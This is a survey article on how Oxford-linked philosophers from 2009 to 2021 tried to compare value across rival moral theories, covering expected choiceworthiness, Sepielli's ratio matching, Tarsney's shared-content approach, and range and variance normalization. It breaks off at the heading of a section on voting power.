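# Intertheoretic value comparisons in Oxford moral uncertainty research, 2009 to 2021

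## Why do moral theories lack a common scale of value?

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant meal out, or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do in either case, but she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she must give it away.

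Someone unsure which moral theory is true should plausibly consider how much is at stake according to each theory, as well as how likely each is to be true. Between 2009 and 2021 a small number of philosophers, many of them at Oxford, tried to turn this idea into a usable rule. The recurring obstacle was that moral theories share no unit of value. Stakes may well be measurable within a single theory, but it is unclear what could make the stakes on one theory larger or smaller than the stakes on another.

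Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. Suppose Alice can buy either a restaurant meal or nets that protect children. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which the meal is slightly more choiceworthy, and 0.4 in a theory on which eating out while children go unprotected is a grave wrong. If she followed the likelier theory, she would go to the restaurant. If she hedged, she would weigh both her credence in each theory and the stakes under it, and she would probably buy the nets. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, finds hedging intuitive in a similar case. Someone who thinks eating meat is most likely permissible, but may be a serious wrong, seems to have some reason to avoid it. That reason gets stronger as their credence that it is wrong increases, and as the possible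 wrong becomes more serious.

The standard way to hedge is to take an average. For each theory, multiply the option's choiceworthiness by the credence in that theory, then add up the results:

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to Tᵢ. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest EC. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden calls the same rule MITE, for "Maximize InterTheoretic Expectation". His formula has a second sum inside the first because he also allows for uncertainty about the facts, so the value of an act on each theory is an average over the act's possible outcomes.

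The main argument for MEC is that expected value is already the orthodox rule for uncertainty about facts, and that people cannot always tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether she is unsure about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make a creature a person. If moral uncertainty called for a different rule, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre to them.

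Some choices require no averaging across theories. In another of their cases, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally, and she thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she can choose it without comparing how much is at stake on each view. Alice cannot choose this way because each of her theories favours a different option.

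### The arbitrary unit

MEC requires numerical values, which decision theorists usually derive from a ranking that includes gambles. If a theory ranks A above B and B above C, and ranks B equal to a coin toss between A and C, then B's value is halfway between theirs. If the theory instead ranks B equal to a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, B's value is nine tenths of the way from C to A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that numbers of this kind can represent an entire ranking if it satisfies transitivity, completeness, continuity and independence.

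When a moral theory's values are represented on an interval scale, the ratios of differences between them are fixed, but the unit and zero point are arbitrary. If a function V represents the theory, so does aV + b, for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, but we can convert between them because both measure temperature. Two rival moral theories have no agreed quantity outside them that would allow such a conversion.

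Changing the arbitrary zero of one theory's scale adds the same amount to the EC of every option, so the order of the options stays the same. Changing the arbitrary unit, however, can change the order. Suppose we have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. On theory 1, option A is better than option B by 1, and on theory 2, B is better than A by 2. If we put the worse option at 0 on each theory, then EC(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and EC(B) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so B has the higher EC. Now multiply theory 1's numbers by 3. The new numbers represent theory 1 equally well, because they rank every option and every gamble as before. But EC(A) is now 1.5 while EC(B) is still 1, so A has the higher EC.

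Using maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC) requires first saying how the size of a difference in choiceworthiness on one theory compares with the size of a difference on another. This is called an intertheoretic comparison. Normalization means choosing one numerical representation for each theory so that all the theories share a scale.

Economists have a version of the same problem. They can represent each person's preferences by a utility function, but its unit is also arbitrary, so they need more information to add utilities across people. Hedden thinks that comparisons between people may be easier than comparisons between moral theories. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, they plausibly suffer to a similar degree. Their shared biology supports this comparison, and he doubts that anything could play the same role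 for moral theories.

All this assumes that a moral theory consists only of a ranking of options. MacAskill (2014) adopts this assumption in *Normative Uncertainty* to make the problem clear, then rejects it. He holds that a theory often includes an account of the nature of value, in which case the theory could fix a unit of value even if its ranking does not. Much of the later disagreement is about whether theories have this extra content and whether it is enough to fix a unit.

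### Total and average happiness

The best-known example comes from population ethics, and Hedden traces it to Derek Parfit's 1984 work. An agent is certain that happiness is what matters but unsure how to rank populations of different sizes. The total view ranks worlds by their total happiness, and the average view ranks them by happiness per person. The agent can adopt a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, from a positive level x to x/2.

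Start with the simplest units. Let the value of a world be its total happiness on the total view, and its average happiness on the average view. The total view then favours the policy by

24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x,

while the average view opposes it by only x/2. Let p be the agent's credence in the average view, with the rest of her credence in the total view. MEC tells her to reject the policy only if

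p × x/2 > (1 − p) × 6 billion × x.

Dividing both sides by x and doubling them gives p > (1 − p) × 12 billion, so p > 12,000,000,000 / 12,000,000,001, or about 99.9999999916%. With these units, a credence of one in ten billion in the total view is enough to determine the decision, a result Hedden calls "crazy".

A natural repair is to multiply the average view's numbers by some large k. Suppose the policy raises the population from 6 billion to N and again halves average happiness from x to x/2. The policy is then better by (N/2 − 6 billion) × x on the total view and worse by kx/2 on the average view. At equal credence, MEC recommends the policy when N is greater than 12 billion + k. If k is 1, MEC recommends the policy in practically every case where the total view does. If k is 12 billion, the two views balance exactly at Hedden's figure of 24 billion people. MEC then follows the average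 view if the population would rise to 20 billion, and the total view if it would rise to 30 billion. The threshold changes with k and with the credences. If the average view has credence p and the total view 1 − p, it is 12 billion + kp/(1 − p).

As the number of people grows, the stakes grow on the total view but not on the average view, so one would expect the total view to win eventually. Hedden does not object to this crossover, but he argues that nothing in either theory determines where it should be, so any choice of k looks arbitrary.

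An example that MacAskill credits to Toby Ord produces the same difficulty for a compromise. Option A is N people at wellbeing 100, option B is 10N people at 99, and option C is 1,000N people at 1. B is 99% as good as the best option on both the average view (99 against 100) and the total view (990N against 1,000N), whatever N is, yet MEC selects it only for some values of N. If the two views have equal credence and one unit of average wellbeing is worth M units of total wellbeing, B beats C only if 98M > 10N, and beats A only if 890N > M. For any fixed M, MEC therefore selects B only when N is between M/890 and 9.8M. It selects A below that range and C above it.

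MacAskill's arithmetic here contains slips. He claims that no single exchange rate could favour B at both N = 1 and N = 1,000, but M = 500 does. His conclusion still holds, because M = 500 favours C at N = 10,000, and every other rate also fails at some value of N.

These two views at least both count happiness, but other pairs of theories have less in common. Tarsney considers someone who divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism, on which she should kill one person to save five, and an absolutist theory that forbids killing the innocent. Hedging would require some number of lives saved at which she ought to switch from refusing to kill to killing. Tarsney asks what basis anyone could have for setting that number at seven rather than six or twelve.

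### Who worked on the problem, and where

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts a seventeenth-century dispute in which Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, and Jesuits defended more permissive rules. Modern philosophers returned to the question of how to act under moral uncertainty late in the twentieth century. James Hudson raised the problem of comparison in 1989, saying that pleasure and self-realization, for example, obviously could not be compared. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that the proper response was to act on the theory most likely to be right. Ted Lockhart's 2000 book instead proposed a general method of comparison, which treats the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory.

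Jacob Ross took up the problem in 2006, and Tarsney credits him with its usual name, the problem of intertheoretic value comparisons. Ross suggested starting from dilemmas where it seems clear what a person with certain credences should do, then inferring which comparisons would justify that choice. Tarsney replies that this leaves the comparisons unexplained, even if the judgments about what to do are reliable.

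The period surveyed begins with *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009), in which Andrew Sepielli looked for a ranking of actions that rival views could share. The paper appeared in *Oxford Studies in Metaethics*, but Sepielli was at Rutgers University, not Oxford. He was completing a doctoral thesis on the same subject, dated 2010, and later worked at the University of Toronto.

The Oxford work began in earnest with William MacAskill. In his Oxford thesis, *Moral uncertainty and intertheoretic comparisons of value*, MacAskill (2010) argued that comparisons between theories hold only sometimes. At the time, he thought that every satisfactory procedure for the cases where they fail must be a "Condorcet extension", a voting rule that always selects an option if it beats each of the others head to head. He had changed his mind by his 2014 doctoral thesis, where he defended the Borda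 rule for theories that only rank options. This rule scores an option by how many others it beats, and it can pass over a head-to-head winner. Krister Bykvist and John Broome supervised the doctoral thesis, and MacAskill also acknowledged a large debt to Ord.

The same people wrote the 2020 book, which MacAskill and colleagues describe as only the second modern book on the subject. They based most of its chapters partly on the 2014 thesis, which cited unpublished work by Ord in many passages. MacAskill and Ord were at Oxford when the book came out, and Bykvist was a professor at Stockholm University. One chapter draws on a paper by MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt about variance normalization, which rescales theories so that the choiceworthiness of options has the same variance under each theory.

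Brian Hedden, the most thorough of the sceptics about comparison, also worked at Oxford, where he was a junior research fellow for two years after completing his doctorate at MIT in 2012 (Dizikes, 2026, *Using reason, again and again*, MIT News). He moved to the University of Sydney in 2015, the year before his paper on MITE came out.

Christian Tarsney wrote the paper on comparisons before taking a post at Oxford. The dates are in Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025). Tarsney was presenting the paper by October 2016, as a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, and visited Oxford as a student in the spring of 2017. After the doctorate, Tarsney spent a year at the University of Groningen. The paper came out in 2018, and Tarsney joined Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that September, staying until 2022. While there, Tarsney published a paper in *Ethics* (2021) on the problems that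 structural differences between moral theories cause for rules like MEC.

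## Can points of agreement between theories set a common scale?

Moral theories that disagree on one question often agree on many others, so one might use the points of agreement to set a common scale for comparing the theories elsewhere. If the difference between options A and B matters equally on two theories, it can serve as a unit for both. But each theory has its own arbitrary unit, so it is unclear what "matters equally" could mean.

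### Matching ratios

In 2009, Sepielli proposed relying on ratios of differences, which stay the same whatever the unit. Find three options, A, B and C, that both theories rank in that order. Check that the ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C is the same on both theories, and give the three options the same numbers on both. Each theory's own ratios then determine the numbers for its other options. In symbols, if

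(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) / (CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)) = (CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)) / (CW₂(B) − CW₂(C)),

then CW₁(A) − CW₁(B) = CW₂(A) − CW₂(B).

Sepielli's later survey, *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the method with factory-farmed meat. Someone is sure that (A) harmlessly raising the wages of unskilled workers is better than (B) buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat, and that B is far better than (C) paying for the cruel treatment of human beings. She doesn't know where buying factory-farmed meat ranks among these. On theory 1, buying it is equivalent to A because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. On theory 2, buying it is equivalent to C because mistreating animals is as bad as mistreating people.

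Suppose the gap between B and C is ten times the gap between A and B. We can then give A, B and C the values 11, 10 and 0 on both theories. Buying the meat is better than buying the alternative by 1 on theory 1 and worse by 10 on theory 2. Under MEC, she should buy the alternative if her credence in theory 2 is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Two theories can agree about several ratios at once, and different ratios can produce different scales. Hedden shows this with the total and average views. If three worlds each contain one person, with happiness 10, 4 and 2 respectively, both views make the difference in value between the first and second worlds three times the difference between the second and third, since (10 − 4) / (4 − 2) = 3. Sepielli's method therefore gives these worlds the values 10, 4 and 2 on both views.

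Now take three worlds with two people each. Both people have happiness 10 in the first world, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. Average happiness is still 10, 4 and 2, but total happiness is 20, 8 and 4. The ratio is again 3 on both views, so the method requires each of these worlds to have the same value on both views. But on the scale already set by the one-person worlds, each has twice as much value on the total view as on the average view. If we set the scale with the two-person worlds instead, the one-person worlds have different values on the two views.

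For any population size n, if we match the views on worlds of n people, one unit of average happiness is worth n units of total happiness, so the multiplier k for the average view is n. The method gives us no reason to prefer one population size to another, so the choice of k is as arbitrary as before.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the same problem arises between utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. How many utilitarian units equal one prioritarian unit depends on the case used to compare them. In their example, the utilitarian value of a life is the number of years lived, and the prioritarian value is the square root of that number. Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live another nine years if saved. Both theories agree that saving both women rather than one is as large an improvement as saving one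 rather than neither. The improvement is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian, so treating it as equally large on both theories makes one prioritarian unit equal nine utilitarian units. If the women are 64 instead, the utilitarian improvement is still 9, but the prioritarian one is √73 − √64, or about 0.54. One prioritarian unit then equals about 16.5 utilitarian units (the book rounds more coarsely and gets 18).

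Agreement about a ratio is weaker than agreement about the size of a difference. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman add that some pairs of theories may not agree on even one ratio. Sepielli accepts that the method fails, and credits the objection to Hedden and to a private communication from Ord in 2008, the year before Sepielli's paper appeared.

### Blame and other links between concepts

Sepielli dropped the method in his 2010 thesis and turned to links between moral concepts, such as wrongness and blame. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, the reasons against it may be equally strong according to both. Hedden likens this to comparing the suffering of two patients.

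However, theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons. Two theories might agree completely about the reasons against stealing, even though one says that nobody ever deserves blame, because people lack the kind of free will it requires, and the other says that people deserve blame even if prior causes determine everything they do. For a consequentialist, whether to blame someone may depend on what the blaming would achieve, not on how wrong the act was.

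MacAskill and colleagues consider several versions of the proposal. If the measure is how strongly the decision-maker would be disposed to blame, it depends partly on her temperament. She might find one theory so depressing that, if it were true, she would be less disposed to do anything. If the measure is how strongly she ought to be disposed to blame, the problem about consequentialism arises again. They think the best version uses how much blame is fitting, and treats the link between fitting blame and the strength of reasons as a fact of metaethics (the study of what morality itself is), so moral theories cannot disagree about it.

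Even this version needs a numerical scale of blameworthiness. Decision theorists would normally construct one from gambles, but here the gambles would be over which moral theory is true, and the objective chance that a theory is true can only be 0 or 1. If the probabilities are credences instead, the proposal is very close to Ross's, which infers comparisons from judgments about what uncertain people should do. MacAskill and colleagues think this gets the explanation backwards. In their view, we already think the stakes are higher on a demanding theory of charity, and that is why we judge that someone with a 20% credence in it should give money away.

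In his thesis, Sepielli also suggested that one pair of options, such as listening to music and killing for fun, might define a unit for every theory, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. MacAskill and colleagues reply that moral theories disagree too much for this. An egoist and a utilitarian will assess that pair very differently, and theories can disagree even about a harmless choice. If someone stops writing to enjoy a cup of tea, the benefit is the same on the total view however many people exist, but on the average view it shrinks as the population grows. Using the cup of tea as a unit would again require an arbitrary choice of population size.

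### Clara and the value of pleasure

Sepielli's 2009 method depends on the pattern of a theory's values, not on what the theory counts as valuable. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* therefore classes it as structural, along with Lockhart's rule. Tarsney instead looks for shared content, such as a kind of good that is valuable for the same reasons under both theories.

Clara is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is valuable in itself, but unsure whether beauty is too. She has credence p in hedonism, on which pleasure is the only basic good, and credence 1 − p in a pluralist theory on which beauty is a basic good as well. Tarsney measures pleasure in hedons, and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty worth one hedon on the pluralist theory. An option's value is then hedons(O) on hedonism and hedons(O) + aesthetons(O) on pluralism. Averaging the two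 gives

EV(O) = p × hedons(O) + (1 − p) × (hedons(O) + aesthetons(O)) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) × aesthetons(O).

Suppose p is 0.6, and Clara can choose either 10 hedons or a mix of 8 hedons and 6 aesthetons. The expected value of the mixed option is 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 10.4, so it beats the 10 hedons, even though Clara thinks hedonism is more likely. The mixed option is worse by 2 on hedonism but better by 4 on pluralism. It is the better choice whenever p is below two thirds.

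The pluralist theory already contains an exchange rate between pleasure and beauty, so no one has to invent one between the two theories. Clara could also divide her credence among many pluralist theories with different exchange rates, even infinitely many, provided that a hedon has the same value on all of them. A pluralist theory can also connect two theories that share no basic good. If one theory values only pleasure and another values only knowledge, Clara can compare them through a third theory that values both, as long as she has some credence in it. Tarsney adds that the exchange rates must be consistent across the pluralist theories Clara uses.

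Tarsney uses the term "comparability class" for a group of theories with enough in common to permit such comparisons. Two theories from MacAskill and colleagues seem to belong to one. On the first, only human lives have value, while on the second, each animal life is also worth half a human life. MacAskill and colleagues find it natural to hold the value of a human life fixed, so that a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories. Adding 800 animals leaves the world's value at 100 on the first theory but raises it to 500 on the second.

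Shared content does not give the total and average views a common scale, though. Happiness is what matters on both, but a hedon has no constant value across them, because its contribution on the average view depends on how many people exist. Clara's two theories can be compared because Tarsney stipulates that they agree exactly on the value of a hedon.

### David's threshold and Simone's range

Theories can also share a rule for dealing with risk. David believes that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, are absolutely forbidden. Anyone with this view needs a rule for cases where it is unclear whether an act is forbidden. David's rule is that a prohibition applies whenever the probability of violating it is greater than 0.5. Tarsney admits that this rule faces serious objections, but thinks it is as plausible as anything else an absolutist can say.

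David can kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people. David is unsure whether Thomas is a malicious attacker or an innocent threat, someone who endangers others through no fault of his own. He is also unsure which of two absolutist theories is true, one that permits killing an innocent threat in defence of others or one that forbids it. Tarsney suggests that David must not kill Thomas if and only if he has a credence above 0.5 that both Thomas is innocent and killing innocent threats is forbidden.

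For example, suppose David has a credence of 0.7 that Thomas is innocent and 0.6 that killing innocent threats is forbidden. If these are independent, his credence that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so he may kill Thomas even though he thinks each claim is more likely true than false.

David's case shows that a shared rule for factual uncertainty can sometimes cover moral uncertainty as well, but the rule doesn't supply a common unit of value. The threshold depends only on credence, and would still be 0.5 if Thomas were about to kill a thousand people, so David can apply it without comparing how much is at stake on his two theories.

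Simone's case is closer to the original problem. She divides her credence between classical utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, which gives the interests of people below some level of wellbeing twice the weight of the interests of people above it. It isn't obvious whether this theory gives more weight to the badly off than utilitarianism does, or less weight to everyone else. Tarsney answers that this depends on why the weights differ. If deprivation is bad over and above the suffering it causes, the interests of the badly off count for more than they do on utilitarianism. If instead everyone's wellbeing is equally valuable, but people who already have enough cannot demand as much from others, the interests of the better off count for less.

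If the sufficientarian theory treats the difference in weight as a brute fact, no exact comparison is available, but Tarsney thinks a rough one may be. Let r be the value the sufficientarian theory assigns to the interests of the badly off, divided by the value utilitarianism assigns to them. Plausibly, the sufficientarian theory gives the badly off at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and gives the better off at most as much. These conditions imply that 1 ≤ r ≤ 2.

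This range is sometimes enough to settle a choice. Suppose Simone has equal credence in the two theories. She can give 10 units of wellbeing to people above the threshold, or a smaller benefit of y units to people below it. Utilitarianism favours the larger benefit by 10 − y. On the sufficientarian theory, a unit is worth r below the threshold and r/2 above it, so helping the people below is better by ry − 5r. MEC recommends helping the people below if r(y − 5) > 10 − y.

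If y is 8, this condition is 3r > 2, which is true for every r in the range. If y is 6, it is r > 4, which is true for none. If y is 7, Simone should help the badly off only if r is greater than 1.5, so she can't determine what to do from the range alone. Tarsney expects the same difficulty with pluralist theories that value both pleasure and beauty but weigh them differently. The reasons for the weights will sometimes fix an exact comparison and sometimes allow only a rough one.

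### Does a hedon keep its value?

In a 1989 paper, Hudson objects to the whole idea. In his example, an agent has a credence of 0.6 that pleasure is the only intrinsic good, and 0.4 that self-realization is. She can produce either 10 hedons and 2 "reals", Hudson's units of self-realization, or 9 hedons and 30 reals. Hudson argues that she cannot weigh the lost hedon against the 28 extra reals. She is certain that the two goods have no common measure, because whichever theory is true, one of them has no intrinsic value.

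Tarsney takes this to be a worry about what could make a comparison true if the true moral theory gives no weight to the false ones. Clara can answer it because her comparisons come from exchange rates within the pluralist theories. Tarsney argues that even if those theories are false, her credence in them, together with true principles of rational choice, can justify how she hedges.

Hudson's agent, as he describes her, can't use that answer. Her credences of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, so she has none left for a theory on which both goods matter. If she had even a very small credence in such a theory, she could use its exchange rate. She should then choose the second act if one real is worth more than about a nineteenth of a hedon, because 0.4 × 28 reals would outweigh 0.6 × 1 hedon. It is a little odd that so small a change in her credences would give her an exact basis for comparison when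 she had none before.

MacAskill and colleagues challenge the exchange rates with an example of a decision-maker who has equal credence in three theories. On the first, a unit of knowledge is worth one hedon. On the second, a unit of beauty is worth one unit of knowledge. On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two hedons. If each unit keeps its value from one theory to the next, a unit of beauty is worth both one hedon and two. They see nothing irrational in the decision-maker's credences.

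They acknowledge that the version of the account in Tarsney's doctoral thesis avoids the contradiction. In that version, a decision-maker should assume that a hedon has the same value on different theories only if other things are equal, and must have some explanation for any difference. But they think this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs to have beliefs about how theories compare. Their objection seems right if Tarsney's account is supposed to explain why comparisons hold. It is less damaging to the 2018 paper, which aims only to show that comparisons are sometimes possible and restricts these indirect comparisons to theories with consistent exchange rates.

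Tarsney also describes a case in which the value of a hedon could differ between theories. Suppose Clara accepts hedonism mainly on the assumption that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and that pleasure has value of this kind. If there are no such facts, she thinks morality can only be the pursuit of whatever people value in a distinctively moral way, which includes beauty and knowledge as well as pleasure. Both theories count pleasure as good, but she has no obvious reason to think that a hedon is worth the same on both. The problem does not arise if her uncertainty about the nature of morality is independent of her uncertainty about which things are good.

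Sepielli doubts that shared values are enough even in simpler cases, since two theories could value the same things in the same ratios and still differ in scale. He now thinks the theories, as the uncertain person understands them, can already include the comparison. He imagines a student who learns about factory farming and begins to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. She concludes that factory farming might be very bad, and it would be strange for her to conclude instead that cruelty to humans might not be so bad. The versions of the two theories she is considering have a fixed relative scale, even though a bare description of them would leave it open.

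Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, develops a similar idea. Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish and has conflicting intuitions about whether animal suffering matters much. Supposing first that it matters little, she assigns a value of 1 to eating the fish and −1 to avoiding it. She then keeps the same unit and supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish is still −1, since missing out on it would frustrate her no more than before, but eating it is now −6. If she gives the two views equal credence, the expected value of avoiding the fish is −1 and that of eating it is −2.5, so she should avoid it.

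Inti can make this comparison because she built both hypotheses herself, using one unit. Someone torn between the published theories of W. D. Ross and Peter Singer has no such unit. Aboodi would therefore amend Tarsney's account so that agreement between theories matters only if the agent's evidence supports treating it as agreement about the amount of value. This change makes the assumption about hedons easier to defend, but it also means that one person might be able to compare two theories that another person cannot.

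Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be "few, small, and far between", and offers no general way to compare a maximizing consequentialist theory with an absolutist one. Yet some comparisons between very different theories seem obvious. In one example, pushing an innocent person in front of a trolley would save another person's life and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. Tarsney finds it intuitive that the killing is more wrong according to Kantianism than preventing the car damage is good according to utilitarianism, but shared content does not explain why.

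## Can the spread of a theory's values set a common scale?

Not every pair of theories can be compared through shared content, so some philosophers have used only the numbers each theory assigns to options. They pick a measure of how spread out these numbers are, such as the gap between the highest and the lowest, and rescale every theory so that the measure is the same for all of them. This method needs only an interval scale for each theory, so it applies to utilitarianism and Kantianism as easily as to two versions of utilitarianism.

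### Lockhart's principle

Lockhart called his rule of equalizing the gap between the best and worst available options the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with two equally likely theories. Theory 1 gives options A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, and theory 2 gives them 0, 90 and 100. With these values, C has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 50, and B has 49.5. But theory 2's unit is arbitrary. Following Lockhart, we divide its values by ten, which makes them 0, 9 and 10. B now has an expected choiceworthiness of 9, and A and C have 5 each. Under the Borda rule all three would tie, because that rule isn't affected by how close B is to the best option on both theories.

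Lockhart defended the principle as a kind of fair competition, like an election in which every vote counts equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli (2013) raised several objections in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, including that the principle leaves no room for a decision that is trivial on one theory and grave on another, and that it makes comparisons change with the options available.

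Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1, on which A is better than B, and 0.4 in theory 2, on which B is better than A. If A and B are the only options, scaling both theories to the same range makes the two differences equally large, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose there is also an option C. Theory 1 gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0, while theory 2 places C halfway between A and B. The gap between A and B is then a tenth of the range on theory 1 but the whole range on theory 2. A's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. B now wins, although C is worse than B on both theories and nobody has learned anything new about A or B.

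Sepielli also found the principle arbitrary, since one could instead equalize the gap between the best option and the average option. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint in 1970 about comparisons between people, suggesting a scale that runs from the worst option to the sum of all the options' values. Applying Lockhart's principle to all conceivable options at once would avoid the shifting comparisons, but the total view has no best or worst conceivable option, because one can always add more happy or miserable people.

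### Cycles and the broad form

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that every narrow method, meaning one that rescales theories afresh within each decision, can produce cycles. Their example has three theories:

| | Theory R (credence 0.4) | Theory S (credence 0.3) | Theory T (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
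| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method can use only which option is better on each theory. After rescaling, the better option leads by the same amount on every theory, so the method picks the option that is better on theories with more combined credence. B beats A because it is better on R and T, which have a combined credence of 0.7. C beats B because it is better on R and S, which also have a combined credence of 0.7. But A beats C because it is better on S and T, which have a combined credence of 0.6. If we instead use the numbers in the table as a fixed scale for all three decisions, the expected values of A, B and C are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and there is no cycle.

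Broad normalization fixes the scale once, over all the decisions the agent might face. It allows a decision about lying to have low stakes on utilitarianism and high stakes on Kantianism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the expected range, or the expected variance, across all the sets of options she might face, so they need a probability for each set. They use her "fundamental prior", the credences she starts from before any evidence, because her current credences change as she learns things and makes decisions, and the scale would change with them.

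This makes the broad form very hard to apply, because she would need to know roughly where an option lies among all the options she might ever have had. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty. They want a standard for which choices are correct, and leave open what rules people should try to follow in practice.

### Giving theories an equal say

To choose between measures of spread, they appeal to a principle of "equal say": theories with the same credence should have the same influence over the agent's decisions. They want to prevent cases like this one. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has the rest of her credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural comparison, based on shared content, gives a life the same value on both theories. She should then almost never lie, even to save billions of people,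 because a millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ is still 10⁹⁴.

The principle of equal say counts against the alternatives that Sepielli and Sen mentioned. Suppose one theory gives four options the values 10, 10, 10 and 0, and its mirror image gives them 0, 0, 0 and 10. The two theories seem to deserve the same influence. The gap between the best option and the mean is 2.5 on the original theory and 7.5 on the mirror image, so equalizing that gap would give the original three times the weight. Equalizing the gap between the mean and the worst option would instead give the mirror image three times the weight.

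Range normalization treats mirror images alike, but it gives too much weight to theories that sort options into only two classes. Sophie has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and a 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the two theories have the same range, lying is as wrong on absolutism as condemning ten billion people to agony is on utilitarianism, so she must not lie. Even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million, the lie would weigh as much as a hundred lives of agony. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this "incredible".

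Three measures of spread pass the test cases: variance, the mean absolute difference between pairs of options, and the mean absolute deviation from the median. MacAskill had already devoted a chapter of his 2014 thesis to variance.

The choice of measure can matter, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent might face choices among four options, A, B, C and D, and gives each option equal weight. Theory P assigns them the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, and theory Q assigns them 4, 5, 10 and 0. She has credence 0.1 in P and 0.9 in Q. C is best on both theories, so any choice that includes it is easy, but today she can choose only between A and B.

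With range normalization, we divide each theory's values by its range, which is 1 for P and 10 for Q. The expected value of A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and that of B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she should choose A. With variance normalization, we divide each theory's values by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is 0.5 for P and about 3.56 for Q. A's advantage on P is then worth 0.1 × 1/0.5 = 0.2, and B's advantage on Q is worth 0.9 × 1/3.56, or about 0.25, so she should choose B.

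The other two measures also favour B, but they require different levels of credence in P before A would win:

| Measure of spread | P | Q | A wins if credence in P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.67 | 5.17 | 11.4% |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 3.56 | 12.3% |
| Mean deviation from the median | 0.5 | 2.75 | 15.4% |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuitions about which of the last three measures is right, so they turn to two formal arguments.

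### Distance from indifference

A uniform theory, which values all options equally, never affects a decision. In their first argument, they therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the uniform theories. With n options, a theory's values are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and the uniform theories form the line on which all coordinates are equal.

With two options, a theory that gives A the value −4 and B the value 1 can be plotted as the point (−4, 1). The nearest uniform theory gives both options the mean value, −1.5, so the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. A second theory, which gives A the value 3 and B the value 4, is only about 0.71 from its nearest uniform theory. Giving the first and second theories equal say requires rescaling them until these distances match.

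For values x₁ to xₙ with mean m, the distance is √Σ(xᵢ − m)². The article calls this the standard deviation, because it defines variance as the sum of the squared differences from the mean. The usual definition, which the 2020 book follows, takes the average of the squared differences, so the distance is √n times the standard deviation. The choice of definition makes no difference within a single decision, because n is the same for every theory. It can matter in the broad form, because the sum gives more weight to decisions with many options.

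The result also depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the nearest uniform theory is at the median, and equal say requires equal mean deviation from the median. If only the largest difference counts, the nearest uniform theory is midway between the best and worst values, and equal say requires equal range. Straight-line distance is appealing because it treats every direction in the space alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that it is not obviously correct here. So this argument alone does not exclude range normalization, which they reject because of cases like Sophie's.

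### Voting power

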